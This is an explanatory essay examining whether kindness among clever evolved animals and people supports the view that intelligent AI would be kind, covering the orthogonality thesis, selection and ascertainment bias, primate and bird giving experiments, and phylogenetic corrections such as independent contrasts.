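# Selection effects in inferring the nature of all minds from evolved ones

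## The claim about intelligence and prosocial drives, and the minds it rests on

Natural selection on Earth produced every mind that anyone studied before modern AI. Many of the cleverest of these minds, human and animal, look after one another. Elephants stand by injured companions, and people give blood to strangers. Some writers conclude that intelligence tends to bring care for others with it, so that a sufficiently intelligent mind of any kind, including an artificial one, would probably be kind. Critics accept most of the observations but dispute the step from them to minds in general. Evolved minds are not a random sample of all possible minds, and the process that produced them may have favoured caring ones. Statisticians call this kind of bias a selection effect, which occurs when the way cases reach an observer depends on the trait under study.

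### Who draws the inference

Few people state the inference as a formal argument. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe it as an unspoken assumption that a better-performing AI system would also be more moral. Some writers do defend it openly, and they start from different evidence.

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working at OpenAI, bases his argument on humans. He grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but compares it to humans with an IQ of 180 who mostly care about heroin. Such people exist, but in his view it normally took some effort to separate their intellect from their goals. Education, he writes, has improved people's goals as well as their means of reaching them, and he credits it with the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He reasons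 that anyone who believes this cannot also believe that knowledge and goals are unrelated in practice.

This reasoning generalizes from people to all minds. Education may well widen the sympathies of creatures that start with some, yet do nothing for a mind that starts with none. Aaronson also cites the Second World War as a "civilization-scale test" in which the more moral side attracted the more thoughtful people and won. The war is a poor test because Nazi race law drove Hans Bethe and Lise Meitner, both on his list of Allied talent, out of Germany whatever they thought of the regime's ethics. Some of the Allies' advantage in talent therefore came from Nazi persecution rather than from thoughtful people choosing the more moral side. The winning side also included Stalin's Soviet Union, which weakens the claim that the more moral side won.

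*Solace*, an essay on an AI commentator's website, bases its claim about intelligence and prosocial drives on evidence from gifted children. The education researcher Miraca Gross reported in 1993 that children at the one-in-10,000 level scored extraordinarily high on the Defining Issues Test. That questionnaire measures how people rank the considerations in a moral dilemma, so a child can score high without behaving generously.

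Simple Heart's blog post *We Are Nowhere Near AGI. That's Bad for Animal Rights* discusses an interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025, Sutskever suggested that human empathy for animals emerges because people model others with the same circuit they use to model themselves, since that is the efficient way to do it. The blogger extends the idea to "humans and other animals", and argues that predicting other creatures is the hardest problem in a social life, that evolved minds solved it by simulating those creatures' feelings, and that AI will therefore become more empathic as it becomes smarter.

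Sutskever himself claimed less. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that evolution made people care about social matters "very, very reliably", even people with serious mental conditions, and that he knew of no good hypothesis for how it did this. If social desires followed from intelligence, there would be little to explain. He is puzzled because evolution seems to have built them in. His main example, the wish to be in good standing with others, also differs from wishing others well.

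*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes a more theoretical route. It argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because both serve a drive towards survival and growth. What an organism learns depends on what it needs, so on this view it is unrealistic to treat intelligence and values as separate. Even if this is true of organisms, the values it ties to intelligence are survival and growth, and a solitary hunter has both. Concluding that intelligence also brings care for others requires a further premise about how the organism lives.

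### Mind, intelligence and prosocial drive

These writers variously use "intelligence" to mean test scores, education, wisdom or skill at reading others. If the word includes moral insight, the claim is true by definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses it for "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". In this sense a brilliant poisoner is intelligent, and whether intelligent minds tend to be kind is an open question that evidence could settle. A mind, here, is any system that forms some picture of its surroundings and acts on that picture to bring things about. This deliberately broad definition covers a crow, a person and a machine that plans. Possible minds are all the minds that could exist, however they came about.

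A prosocial drive is a motive to benefit others for their own sake. Plenty of behaviour benefits others without any such motive. An elephant spreads the seeds of the fruit it eats, and a shopkeeper treats customers well so that they come back.

Biologists define altruism without reference to motives. An act is altruistic if it lowers the actor's own fitness (roughly, its expected number of offspring) and raises another's. A honeybee that stings a bear dies and its colony benefits, so the act is altruistic whatever the bee's motive. W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 that selection favours such acts when r × b > c, where c is the number of offspring the actor loses, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related, which is 1/2 for full siblings. An animal that forgoes one offspring so that a full sibling can raise three more meets this condition, since 1/2 × 3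 is 1.5, which is greater than 1. Hamilton's rule is one of the "specific conditions" that *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and advanced AI, attaches to the evolution of altruism and cooperation.

Psychological altruism, the other sense, means that the agent's ultimate aim is someone else's good. This is the kind that matters for a prosocial drive, and an animal can have it without evolutionary altruism, or the reverse. The bee may have evolutionary altruism without any real motive. A mother who loves her child has the motive, but a biologist would not call her care altruistic, because raising her own offspring adds to her fitness. So counting the animals that reduce their own fitness to help others doesn't tell us how many care about others.

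Helping for gain needs watching for a different reason. Any agent that can plan will see that partners are useful while they have something to offer, so intelligence alone supplies a motive to help them. To distinguish this from a prosocial drive, one can remove the payoff and see whether the help continues. Bostrom points out an awkward intermediate case, in which an agent might deliberately come to value keeping its commitments as an end in itself, so that others will trust it with better deals. Intelligence could then lead to something resembling decency, but only where others can check the agent's goals, and keeping one's word still falls short of wishing people well.

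### The orthogonality thesis

The standard contrary view is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues as an end rather than as a means to something else. Bostrom allows for weak constraints. For example, a system with very little intelligence could not hold very complicated goals, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

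*Orthogonality*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a short version of the reasoning. A person who must make tiny titanium cubes to feed their family can work out how to make them very efficiently, and won't stop because cubes are boring. In a second mind, the same calculations could steer action directly, with no family to feed. That mind should be as capable as the person, because the calculations are the same. It could also know everything about ethics and not act on any of it.

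Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis. He concedes that it is false if taken literally, and excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be an idiot!") and goals so complicated that checking them would cripple the agent. He also drops the idea that intelligence and goals vary freely, and claims only that high-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

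The argument begins with idealised agents that have unlimited computing power. The theory of these agents is explicit, and the same decision procedure works for any goal. Armstrong then imagines giving such an agent a goal G and the task of designing a real-world mind to pursue it. If the agent succeeds, a capable real-world mind with goal G is possible. Someone who denies this has to say that no designer, no human society with a million years to work on it, no training method and no evolutionary pressure could ever produce an efficient mind with that goal. Armstrong thinks this claim is far too strong to make without an argument, and for most goals it does seem too strong. Still, he shifts the burden of proof more than he meets it, since whether the idealised agent would succeed is the point in dispute.

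The inference from evolved minds is the main empirical evidence that anyone brings against the orthogonality thesis. How much it threatens the thesis depends on what the thesis claims. In a footnote, Bostrom says that most combinations of goal and intelligence are *logically possible*, which does not imply that they would be easy to build. A world in which 99 of every 100 clever minds were kind would be compatible with his thesis, provided the hundredth could exist. But "orthogonal" sounds like "uncorrelated", and Aaronson attacks that reading. He rejects only what he calls the practically relevant version and proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" in its place. In statistics, the correlation between two quantities equals the cosine of the angle between them when each is measured from its own average and treated as a vector. The correlation is zero at 90 degrees, about 0.17 at 80 and about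 0.34 at 70, so a pretty large angle would mean a weak but real tendency for clever minds to be decent.

### Always, usually, can

"Intelligence brings prosocial drives" can mean any of three things, and the evidence bears on each differently.

The strongest claim is that intelligence *always* brings prosocial drives, so that every mind above some level of intelligence has a motive to benefit others. This contradicts the orthogonality thesis. No number of benevolent minds could prove the claim, because a single mind above that level without the motive would refute it. Armstrong discusses a similar claim, which he calls convergence, that every superintelligence humans could design would end up with one of a small set of goals. He replies that designers with other goals would foresee this and do everything they could to prevent it, so convergence would have to happen despite their efforts.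 He also repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

The claim that intelligence *usually* brings prosocial drives is about proportions, and most people who make the inference seem to want this version. It is compatible with Bostrom's thesis but not with the uncorrelated reading. It covers two claims that are easy to confuse: that most intelligent minds have prosocial drives, and that intelligent minds have them more often than unintelligent ones do. If 80 percent of intelligent species and 80 percent of unintelligent ones cared for others, the first claim would be true, but intelligence would have nothing to do with it. A list of intelligent, caring animals is evidence only about the first claim, because testing the second also requires looking at unintelligent animals.

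The claim that intelligence *can* come with prosocial drives needs only one example, and humans are one unless all human kindness is disguised self-interest. No bias in the sample can change that. Nobody in this dispute needs to deny the claim, and we can't infer from it what the next mind will be like.

Selection effects are therefore a problem almost entirely for the middle claim. "Most minds" could mean most species on Earth, most minds that evolve anywhere, or most possible minds, so both sides could agree about every animal on Earth and still disagree about minds in general. Critics often concede a good deal on the narrower readings. Bostrom says that an intelligent alien from a social species might well show in-group loyalty and resent free-riders, because evolution would have shaped it too, while an artificial mind need not care about such things at all. In a dialogue in *Orthogonality*,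 one character expects love and friendship to arise in quite a few evolved species but is less hopeful about machines.

### The minds in the sample

The evolved minds that people cite come from a handful of lineages. For each lineage, the table gives the age of its last common ancestor with humans, the most recent species from which both descend. The dates are rounded, and estimates for the older splits differ by tens of millions of years.

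| Lineage | Last common ancestor with humans | What the ancestor was |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees and bonobos | 6–7 million years ago | an African ape |
| Gorillas | 8–10 million years ago | an African ape |
| Orangutans | about 14 million years ago | an early great ape |
| Whales and dolphins | about 90 million years ago | a small mammal |
| Elephants | about 100 million years ago | a small mammal |
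| Crows and parrots | about 300 million years ago | an early land vertebrate |
| Octopuses | at least 560 million years ago | a tiny wormlike animal |

The spread of dates gives the list its appeal. In slides on what observers can infer from their own evolution, Carl Shulman notes that fairly impressive intelligence seems to have arisen in several branches of vertebrates and in some invertebrates, such as octopuses. He adds that these animals' nervous systems share an ancient origin.

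Octopuses are also an odd fit for the list because they are clever but mostly solitary, and nobody cites them as examples of kindness. The other animals are mostly social, and researchers often identify them with tests that they take to measure both intelligence and social ability. Scientific American's *The Social Genius of Animals* lists great apes, elephants, bottlenose dolphins, orcas and magpies as species that recognise themselves in a mirror, and treats the result as a sign of "social prowess". The inference from "clever" to "social" is weak when the same test is used to measure both.

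### Samples, populations and nets

A population is everything a claim is about, and a sample is the part of it that someone has examined. The astronomer Arthur Eddington gave the classic example of how the two can differ. A man studies the fish in a lake using a net with a five-centimetre mesh. Every fish he catches is longer than five centimetres, so he concludes that the lake has no smaller ones. His measurements are correct, but he fails to consider that smaller fish could have slipped through the net.

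Catching a thousand more fish with the same net does not help the fisherman learn whether the lake has small ones, because the net catches only long fish. Statisticians express this with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. An all-long catch is certain whether the lake has no small fish or millions of them, so the ratio is 1 and the catch is no evidence either way.

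Most real filters let some exceptions through and rarely act directly on the trait in question, which makes them harder to spot. Suppose the man cares about colour. The lake holds 100 long fish and 900 short ones. Ninety of each are silver, so 18 percent of all the fish are silver. His net catches only long fish, so 90 percent of his catch is silver, and he concludes that most fish in the lake are too. The net selects only for length, but long fish are more often silver.

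The critics suspect that the sample of evolved minds is biased in this second way. A mind enters the sample only if natural selection built it, on this planet, in a lineage that lasted long enough to leave something for people to study. Kindness is not a condition for inclusion, but if living in groups helps a lineage become clever and also gives it a motive to look after others, then group living has the same role as length in the lake example. The proportion of caring minds could then be high among clever animals but low among possible minds, and adding another species of ape or dolphin to the list would not reveal the difference.

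## What tests of animals and people show about intelligence and prosociality

If intelligence tends to bring prosocial drives with it, more intelligent evolved minds should help others more often. Researchers can look for this pattern before correcting the sample for bias. They have made this comparison, or something close to it, in primates, birds and people.

### Giving among primates

Most experiments on animal generosity are hard to compare because small changes in the payoffs or the choice of partners can reverse a result. Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014) therefore gave one standard test to 24 groups from 15 primate species in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*. The species were two lemurs, seven monkeys from the Americas, two macaques and four apes (gibbons, siamangs, chimpanzees and humans). The human participants were three groups of Swiss kindergarten children.

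The animals stayed in their home cage with their group. A board with a handle and a food bowl sat on sloping rails outside the wire mesh. An animal could bring the board within reach by pulling the handle, but the board slid away when the animal let go. During training, the bowl was beside the handle, so an animal could hold on with one hand and eat with the other. In the test, the bowl was more than two arms' lengths from the handle, so the puller could not reach the food, and another animal could eat only while the puller held the board in place.

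Each group had five test sessions of 70 such trials, alternating with five control sessions in which the bowl was empty. A species' score was the percentage of trials in the last two test sessions in which food reached another group member, counting only givers that pulled significantly more often when there was food than when there was none. In groups that kept giving, the researchers then blocked access to the food with a fine grid. An animal that pulls because it can't resist the sight of food should keep pulling, while one that pulls to feed others should gradually stop.

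Species varied widely in how often they delivered food. Lion-tailed macaques delivered none in the last two sessions, while lion tamarins, small monkeys that help raise their relatives' young, delivered it in 98.6 percent of trials in the final session.

Burkart and colleagues then fitted a separate statistical model for each proposed explanation, allowing for how closely the species are related. They ranked the models by AICc, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. Shared infant care, meaning the care young receive from animals other than their mother, was the best predictor by a wide margin. The best model based on brain size, the stand-in for cognitive ability, scored 19.9 points worse when the analysis left out humans and 29.3 points worse when it included them. Because each model had a single predictor, the 19.9-point gap converts into a likelihood ratio, with the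 giving scores e^(19.9/2), or about 21,000, times more probable under the best infant-care model than under the best brain-size model. With only 14 non-human species, that figure depends heavily on the assumed distribution of the scatter, so it indicates only that infant care fit the data much better than brain size did.

On its own, brain size had a weak but significant relation with giving, with bigger-brained species giving less. The relation was no longer significant once the model also included infant care. Human children fitted the pattern of the other primates, and their giving was within one standard deviation of the level predicted from how much humans share infant care.

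This result counts against the idea that intelligence brings prosocial drives, but the test has limits. Total brain size is a crude measure of intelligence, since large animals have large brains. The test also measures only unsolicited giving. Other great apes help when a companion shows that it needs something, so they might rank higher on a test of that kind of help. A 2021 dataset note, *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014_The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, reports that 11 of the 15 species contributed a single group, so one unusual group could determine the score for a whole species. Extensive shared care also evolved in only two primate lineages, humans and the family of marmosets and tamarins, so there are fewer independent cases than species.

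### Crows, ravens and parrots

Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020), in *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, adapted the apparatus for birds of the crow family. A bird that landed on one perch tipped a seesaw, which brought food within reach of a second perch. The first bird had to stay on its perch until another bird had taken the food. The team tested 72 birds in 11 groups from eight species. Two groups of azure-winged magpies delivered 98 and 64 percent of the food. Carrion crows delivered 57 percent, jackdaws 33, ravens 21, large-billed crows 16, rooks 2 and Siberian jays none.

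Intelligence does not obviously explain this spread. Horn and colleagues see no reason to think that the species that gave little are less cognitively developed than the generous ones. Among New Caledonian crows, which are known for making tools, one group delivered 70 percent of the food, almost all of it through one juvenile, and the other group, which had only two birds, delivered none.

Breeding habits were a better predictor. Birds from species in which helpers assist the parents landed on the giving perch more often, mainly because of the females, and males from colony-nesting species landed on it more often than males from territorial ones. The result for females was fragile. It held in only two of the eight repeat analyses that each left out one species, and only two of the species had helpers at the nest.

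African grey parrots are the best-known example of an intelligent bird that helps others. In a question-and-answer sheet for the Max Planck Society, Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern describe their 2020 experiment. They trained parrots to trade metal rings for pieces of nut, then put two birds in adjoining chambers. Only one bird had rings, and only its neighbour had an open hole through which to trade them. Seven of eight grey parrots passed rings to the neighbour in their first trial. They passed fewer when the neighbouring chamber was empty or when the neighbour couldn't trade either. Blue-headed macaws, the other species tested, did not help.

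Ravens did little better in a similar test. Massen, Lambert and colleagues (2015), in *Subadult ravens generally don't transfer valuable tokens to conspecifics*, gave eight young ravens a total of 320 bottle tops as tokens in each condition. The birds passed 16 when a partner could trade them for food, 5 when the partner couldn't, and 13 when the next compartment was empty. One male made 10 of the 16 transfers to partners who could trade. The ravens did want the food, because they traded 318 of 320 tokens when they could trade for themselves.

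In these results, grey parrots look kind, and macaws and ravens do not. The ranking changed when Brucks, Dam and colleagues gave parrots the seesaw test in *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality* (2025). The macaws delivered 94 percent of the food and the grey parrots 25 percent. Results for two corvids also conflict. Carrion crows and azure-winged magpies were the most consistent givers among Horn's birds, but a 2021 study with tokens is titled *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies*.

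| Species | Food delivered in the seesaw test | Behaviour in the token test |
|---|---|---|
| African grey parrot | 25% | 7 of 8 birds gave on the first trial |
| Blue-headed macaw | 94% | gave very few tokens |
| Azure-winged magpie | 98% and 64% | no prosocial tendency |
| Carrion crow | 57% | no prosocial tendency |
| Common raven | 21% | gave about as many as in the controls |

If both tests measured one underlying drive, the two columns should roughly agree, but they do so only for the ravens. The grey parrots' score also varied within the seesaw test. They delivered 85 and 93 percent of the food in the first two sessions, 17.5 and 32.5 percent in the last two, and 82.5 percent when the researchers repeated the test after a break. Brucks and colleagues suspect that individual birds monopolised the apparatus and kept others off the receiving perch. If so, a species' score can depend on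 which bird dominates the group.

### Motive, habit and payback

These experiments count deliveries, so they don't directly measure a prosocial drive, which is a motive. The control conditions rule out some rival explanations, such as playing with the apparatus, but not all of them.

Payback could explain some of the grey parrots' giving. The researchers' article in The Conversation, *African grey parrots help each other in times of need*, explains that the two parrots swapped roles after each trial, and that birds gave more to partners who had given them more. The first-trial gifts are good evidence of an unselfish motive, because the birds did not yet know that the roles would change, but trade could also explain the later gifts. Massen and colleagues never let a pair of ravens swap roles, in order to rule out payback, and their birds gave almost nothing. Ravens may care less about their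 partners than grey parrots do, or they may have had less to gain from giving.

Clever birds can also exploit a test's design. In the seesaw experiment with parrots, every sixth trial let the bird on the giving perch feed itself, to keep the birds interested. Two galahs and two eclectus parrots discovered that stepping on the perch repeatedly during the control sessions made those trials come sooner. The eclectus group delivered food in 99.2 percent of test trials, but in only 48.8 percent when the two eclectus parrots that did this were excluded. The overall pattern across species remained after the exclusions, but some of the apparent generosity may have come from clever birds trying to feed themselves.

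Habit is another possible explanation for apparent generosity. In a different kind of test, a bird chooses between feeding only itself and feeding itself and a partner. According to the review *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, grey parrots and kea picked the generous option without seeming to understand what it did. Brucks and colleagues add that the birds kept choosing it when it brought the partner nothing. In the seesaw tests, only 12 of 55 corvids and 6 of 32 parrots landed significantly more often when they could feed a companion than in either control condition. Horn and colleagues point out that some of the others may have understood the task but been too slow to reach the perch, so this measure could also miss birds that were willing to feed a companion.

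A failure to give is just as ambiguous. Massen's ravens buried about half their tokens in the sand when they couldn't trade them, perhaps expecting to trade them later, and a few pushed tokens through the mesh where no experimenter was sitting. Massen and colleagues suspect that most of the birds never understood the task. Chimpanzees often seem indifferent to others when they choose between visible portions of food, but in other experiments they help a companion reach its goal.

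Taken at face value, the evidence from animals suggests that some intelligent animals will feed others with no immediate gain for themselves, but not that more intelligent animals do so more often. Among primates, the more intelligent ones do so less often, if anything, and nobody has yet shown a positive relationship in corvids or parrots.

### Intelligence and cooperation in people

Studies of people have much larger samples and better measures of intelligence than studies of animals. Economists often study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, formed groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar,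 and had them play repeatedly. In the study's first version, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), both kinds of group cooperated at similar rates at first. The more intelligent groups then came to cooperate almost fully, while cooperation declined in the others.

This is the clearest positive link between intelligence and helpful behaviour in the evidence, but selfish players could produce it. Suppose each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5. After every round there is a three-in-four chance of another, so the game lasts four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate expect 12 points each. If one player defects from the start and the other never cooperates again, the defector expects 5 points from the first round and 3 from the rest, for a total of 8.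 Someone who cares only about points should therefore cooperate, if they can think beyond the first round. In a single-round game, the same person should defect.

Proto and colleagues found that intelligence had a strong effect in games with a trade-off between short-run gains and long-run losses, where planning ahead should help whatever the player's motives. Agreeableness, the personality trait closest to kindness, had only a temporary effect on cooperation. A later experiment by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, also suggests that intelligent players cooperate for strategic reasons. Cooperation fell when players learned how intelligent their partners were, because the more intelligent players trusted less able partners less. In another game, where both players gain by coordinating but each prefers a different outcome, the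 more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

Psychopathy could allow a more direct check on motives, since its symptoms include callousness and a lack of remorse. If a strong version of the kindness claim were true, highly intelligent psychopaths would hardly exist. Counting them is difficult because the result depends on where researchers recruit. If intelligent psychopaths are better at avoiding arrest, prison samples will contain too few of them and make psychopaths look less intelligent than they are.

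### How a species comes to be tested

Ascertainment bias is a selection effect that occurs when researchers are more likely to find or examine cases with certain traits. Animal research closely parallels the prison example, because a species must tolerate captivity and handling before anyone can test it. Most of the animals in Burkart's experiment lived in zoos and primate centres. Massen's ravens had human foster parents from the start, and Brucks's parrots were captive-bred. Horn's team got only 3 of 12 rooks used to the apparatus. The only birds the team tested in the wild were Siberian jays, which gave nothing, although the setting may have distracted them.

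Testing captive animals could make generosity look more common than it is. Suppose that 20 of 100 species are generous, and that 60 percent of these settle in captivity because they are calmer around others, compared with 20 percent of the rest. Researchers could then test 12 generous species and 16 others, and would estimate that 43 percent of species are generous.

The seesaw and sliding-board tests also exclude solitary species, because an animal can feed its group only if it lives in one. Horn and colleagues chose corvids partly because they combine primate-like brains and abilities with a rich social life, and all eight species they tested live in groups for at least part of their lives. Their results therefore can't show how an intelligent animal without companions would behave.

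The criteria for intelligence are also selective, because people tend to recognise intelligence that resembles their own. Brucks and von Bayern note that crows and parrots are nicknamed "feathered apes" because their problem-solving resembles that of great apes. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) similarly criticises humans for measuring evolutionary success by technology and control of the environment, which are products of human intelligence, and then concluding that intelligence is the key to success. An animal whose abilities are unlike ours may never be considered intelligent, however it treats its companions.

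Some tests of helping also require intelligence by design. *Individual Goffin´s cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana) show flexible targeted helping* (2021) lists what an animal needs to hand a partner the right tool. It must know what each tool does, recognise which one the partner needs, pick it out from several and want to help. The first three requirements are cognitive. Suppose half of 100 clever species and half of 100 less clever ones want to help, and the test detects this motive in 80 percent of the clever helpers but only 20 percent of the less clever ones. The published record would show 40 helpful species among the clever and 10 among the rest, even though the motive was equally common in both groups.

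Burkart and colleagues reduced this bias by choosing a task simple enough for small-brained monkeys. Some bias probably remains, since an animal still had to learn how the board worked before its giving could count. But that would tend to make clever species look more generous than they are, so it can't explain why the bigger-brained primates gave less.

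## Shared ancestry and the number of independent cases

Chimpanzees, gorillas and humans may resemble one another only because each kept traits of their common ancestor, a species of ape that lived about nine million years ago. If that ape was clever and looked after its companions, the combination arose once and all three lineages inherited it. The three species would then count as one independent piece of evidence about clever minds rather than three.

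Felsenstein (1985) described the statistical side of this problem in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*. He imagined a researcher who measures brain size and body size in eight species and fits a line to the eight points. If all eight species diverged from one ancestor at the same time and then evolved separately, the points are independent. If they instead form four pairs of close relatives, the two species in each pair have nearly the same measurements, so there are effectively only about four independent points. The researcher would test the line with six degrees of freedom (eight points minus two for the slope and intercept) when the true number is closer to two, and would therefore find a significant relationship far too often when none exists.

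Felsenstein's worst case has 40 species in two groups of 20, with two traits that evolve without any connection. Early on, the ancestors of the two groups happen to drift apart in both traits. A graph of one trait against the other then shows two clouds of points. A line through them slopes upwards, and the slope is significant by an ordinary test. Felsenstein put the number of independent points nearer to 3 than to 40.

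Choosing species at random does not make them independent cases. Suppose that two ancient species each leave 100 descendant species almost identical to themselves. A random sample of 50 of the 200 still provides, in effect, only two data points. A straight line fits any two points, so a close fit between two traits in the sample would not show that the traits are related.

### Drift along a family tree

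Correcting for ancestry requires a model of how relatives come to resemble each other. Felsenstein used Brownian motion, in which a trait such as brain size changes by small random steps up or down. After a time v, the total change is normally distributed with mean zero and variance proportional to v. When a lineage splits in two, both branches start from the same value and then change independently.

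The resemblance between two living species then depends on how long their ancestors were one species. If all the species on a tree are alive today, the correlation between any two is the time they spent as one lineage divided by the age of the tree. On a tree that began 10 million years ago, two species that parted 2 million years ago have a correlation of 0.8, and two that parted at the beginning have a correlation of zero.

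Few biologists believe that behaviour literally drifts like this, but several other models produce the same pattern of correlations, including evolution by sudden jumps at random times and selection that tracks a randomly changing environment (Ané 2008, *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*).

### What a group of relatives is worth

The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the correlated cases at hand. The simplest version assumes that every pair of species has the same correlation r. The average of n independent measurements, each with variance s², has a variance of s²/n. If the measurements are correlated, each one shares part of its error with the n − 1 others, and the variance of the average grows to (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The number of independent cases that would give the same variance is therefore

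effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Fifteen species with a correlation of r = 0.5 give 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.5), or about 1.9 independent cases. A hundred species give 1.98. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, so at this correlation no number of species provides more than two independent cases.

| Number of species | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 15 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 1.10 |
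| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| Upper limit (1/r) | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

The ceiling exists because the shared part of the error never averages out. If an accident early in a group's history made its common ancestor unusually kind, every descendant starts from that accident, and measuring more descendants only gives a more precise estimate of the accident's effect.

The same formula applies to a yes-or-no trait, since a proportion is an average of ones and zeros. Suppose that 12 of 15 clever species, or 80 percent, care for others. If the 15 species are independent, the standard error of that figure is about 10 percentage points. With an effective sample size of 1.9, it is about 29 points, so the true proportion could easily be one half.

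Species on a real family tree are related to different degrees, so the correlations differ from pair to pair. In that case, the effective sample size is the sum of all the entries of the inverse of the correlation matrix. Ané used this formula and also got small values, 5.54 for a study of flower size in 25 plant species and 6.11 for a tree of 49 mammals.

She also proved that the effective sample size cannot exceed kT/t, however many species are added, where k is the number of branches leaving the root of the tree, t is the length of the shortest of them, and T is the height of the tree. For a 90-million-year-old group that began with two lineages, each of which went 30 million years before it split again, the limit is 2 × 90/30 = 6. On both of her trees, 15 well-chosen species carried nearly as much information about the ancestral value as the full set.

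Bartoszek (2015), in *Phylogenetic effective sample size*, analyzed more data sets and found that the number of independent cases depends heavily on the trait. For estimating typical body size, 233 primate species count as about 6 cases. He considers that measure too narrow for some purposes and prefers one that adds up the share of each species' variation that can't be predicted from the other species. By that measure, the 233 primates count as about 20 cases. For estimating the typical level of a trait in a set of 40 Madagascan frogs, the set counts as about 4 cases for body length but the full 40 for range size, because range size hardly follows ancestry.

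Helping behaviour could be more like the frogs' ranges than their bodies. In the seesaw tests by Horn and colleagues, rooks gave almost nothing and carrion crows gave often, though both are in the genus *Corvus*. If the scores are reliable, a trait that varies this much among close relatives is only weakly shaped by shared ancestry. But noisy measurement would scatter the scores in the same way, and the parrot results that reversed between tests suggest that there is plenty of noise. Nobody has a good estimate of r for prosocial drives, so the figure of 1.9 only illustrates the effect of a moderate correlation.

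Felsenstein allowed an exception for traits that respond almost immediately to natural selection in the present environment. The history of such a trait doesn't matter, so species can count as separate cases. He added that a correlation between two such traits might merely reflect their response to the same environmental factor.

### Comparing changes instead of species

Shared ancestry is much less of a problem for testing whether two traits go together than for estimating how common or how strong a trait is. Felsenstein's method of independent contrasts tests for such a relationship using the differences between species as data, instead of the species themselves. Two sister species began with identical trait values, so any difference between them arose after they split and is independent of evolution in the rest of the tree.

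In an invented example, species A and B diverged 2 million years ago, as did C and D. The lineage leading to A and B split from the one leading to C and D 9 million years ago, so each lineage lasted 7 million years before splitting again. A researcher has scored all four species for intelligence and for giving.

| Species | Intelligence | Giving |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 12 |
| C | 5 | 2 |
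| D | 3 | 4 |

Independent contrasts give a different result from the raw correlation between intelligence and giving across the four species. The raw correlation is 0.82, which looks like good support for the idea that clever animals are kind.

1. Subtract B from A. The difference is +4 in intelligence and −2 in giving. Each branch is 2 million years long, so the variance of the difference is 2 + 2 = 4 and its standard deviation is 2. Dividing by that puts all the contrasts on one scale and gives +2 and −1.
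2. Subtract D from C in the same way. The differences are +2 and −2, which become +1 and −1.
3. Replace each pair with an estimate of its ancestor. The branches are equal, so a plain average will do: 12 and 11 for the ancestor of A and B, 4 and 3 for the ancestor of C and D. (With unequal branches the species on the shorter one would get more weight.)
4. Lengthen the branches below the two ancestors, because an estimated value is less certain than a measured one. The extra length is (2 × 2)/(2 + 2) = 1, so each branch goes from 7 to 8.
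5. Subtract one ancestor from the other. The difference is +8 in both traits, its variance is 8 + 8 = 16, and dividing by 4 gives +2 and +2.

Four species produce three contrasts, and n species always produce n − 1. The order of subtraction is arbitrary, so the correlation must be measured around zero instead of the average. The correlation is 0.14. The cleverer species gives less in both pairs of close relatives, and nearly all of the original correlation came from one old split.

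Correcting real data for shared ancestry can raise or lower an estimate, and the correction works well with enough species. Ané proved that estimates of how one trait changes with another have a variance that shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of species n grows, even on a tree where the typical level of each trait can't be estimated precisely however many species are added. Each pair of sister species gives independent evidence of whether the two traits change together, and using it doesn't require knowing the traits of their common ancestor.

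Shared ancestry therefore weakens one version of the claim that intelligence usually brings prosocial drives much more than the other. The more affected version is that most intelligent minds have such drives. This is a claim about a typical level, and 15 related species might count as only two independent cases for it. The other version is that intelligent minds have these drives more often than unintelligent ones do. This is a claim about a correlation, and the same 15 species could supply 14 independent comparisons. A list of intelligent, prosocial animals supports only the first version.

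The method requires the shape and branch lengths of the family tree, and change in separate branches must be independent. Felsenstein listed ways this independence can fail. For example, selection may keep pushing a lineage in one direction for a long time, or separate lineages may face the same weather or predators.

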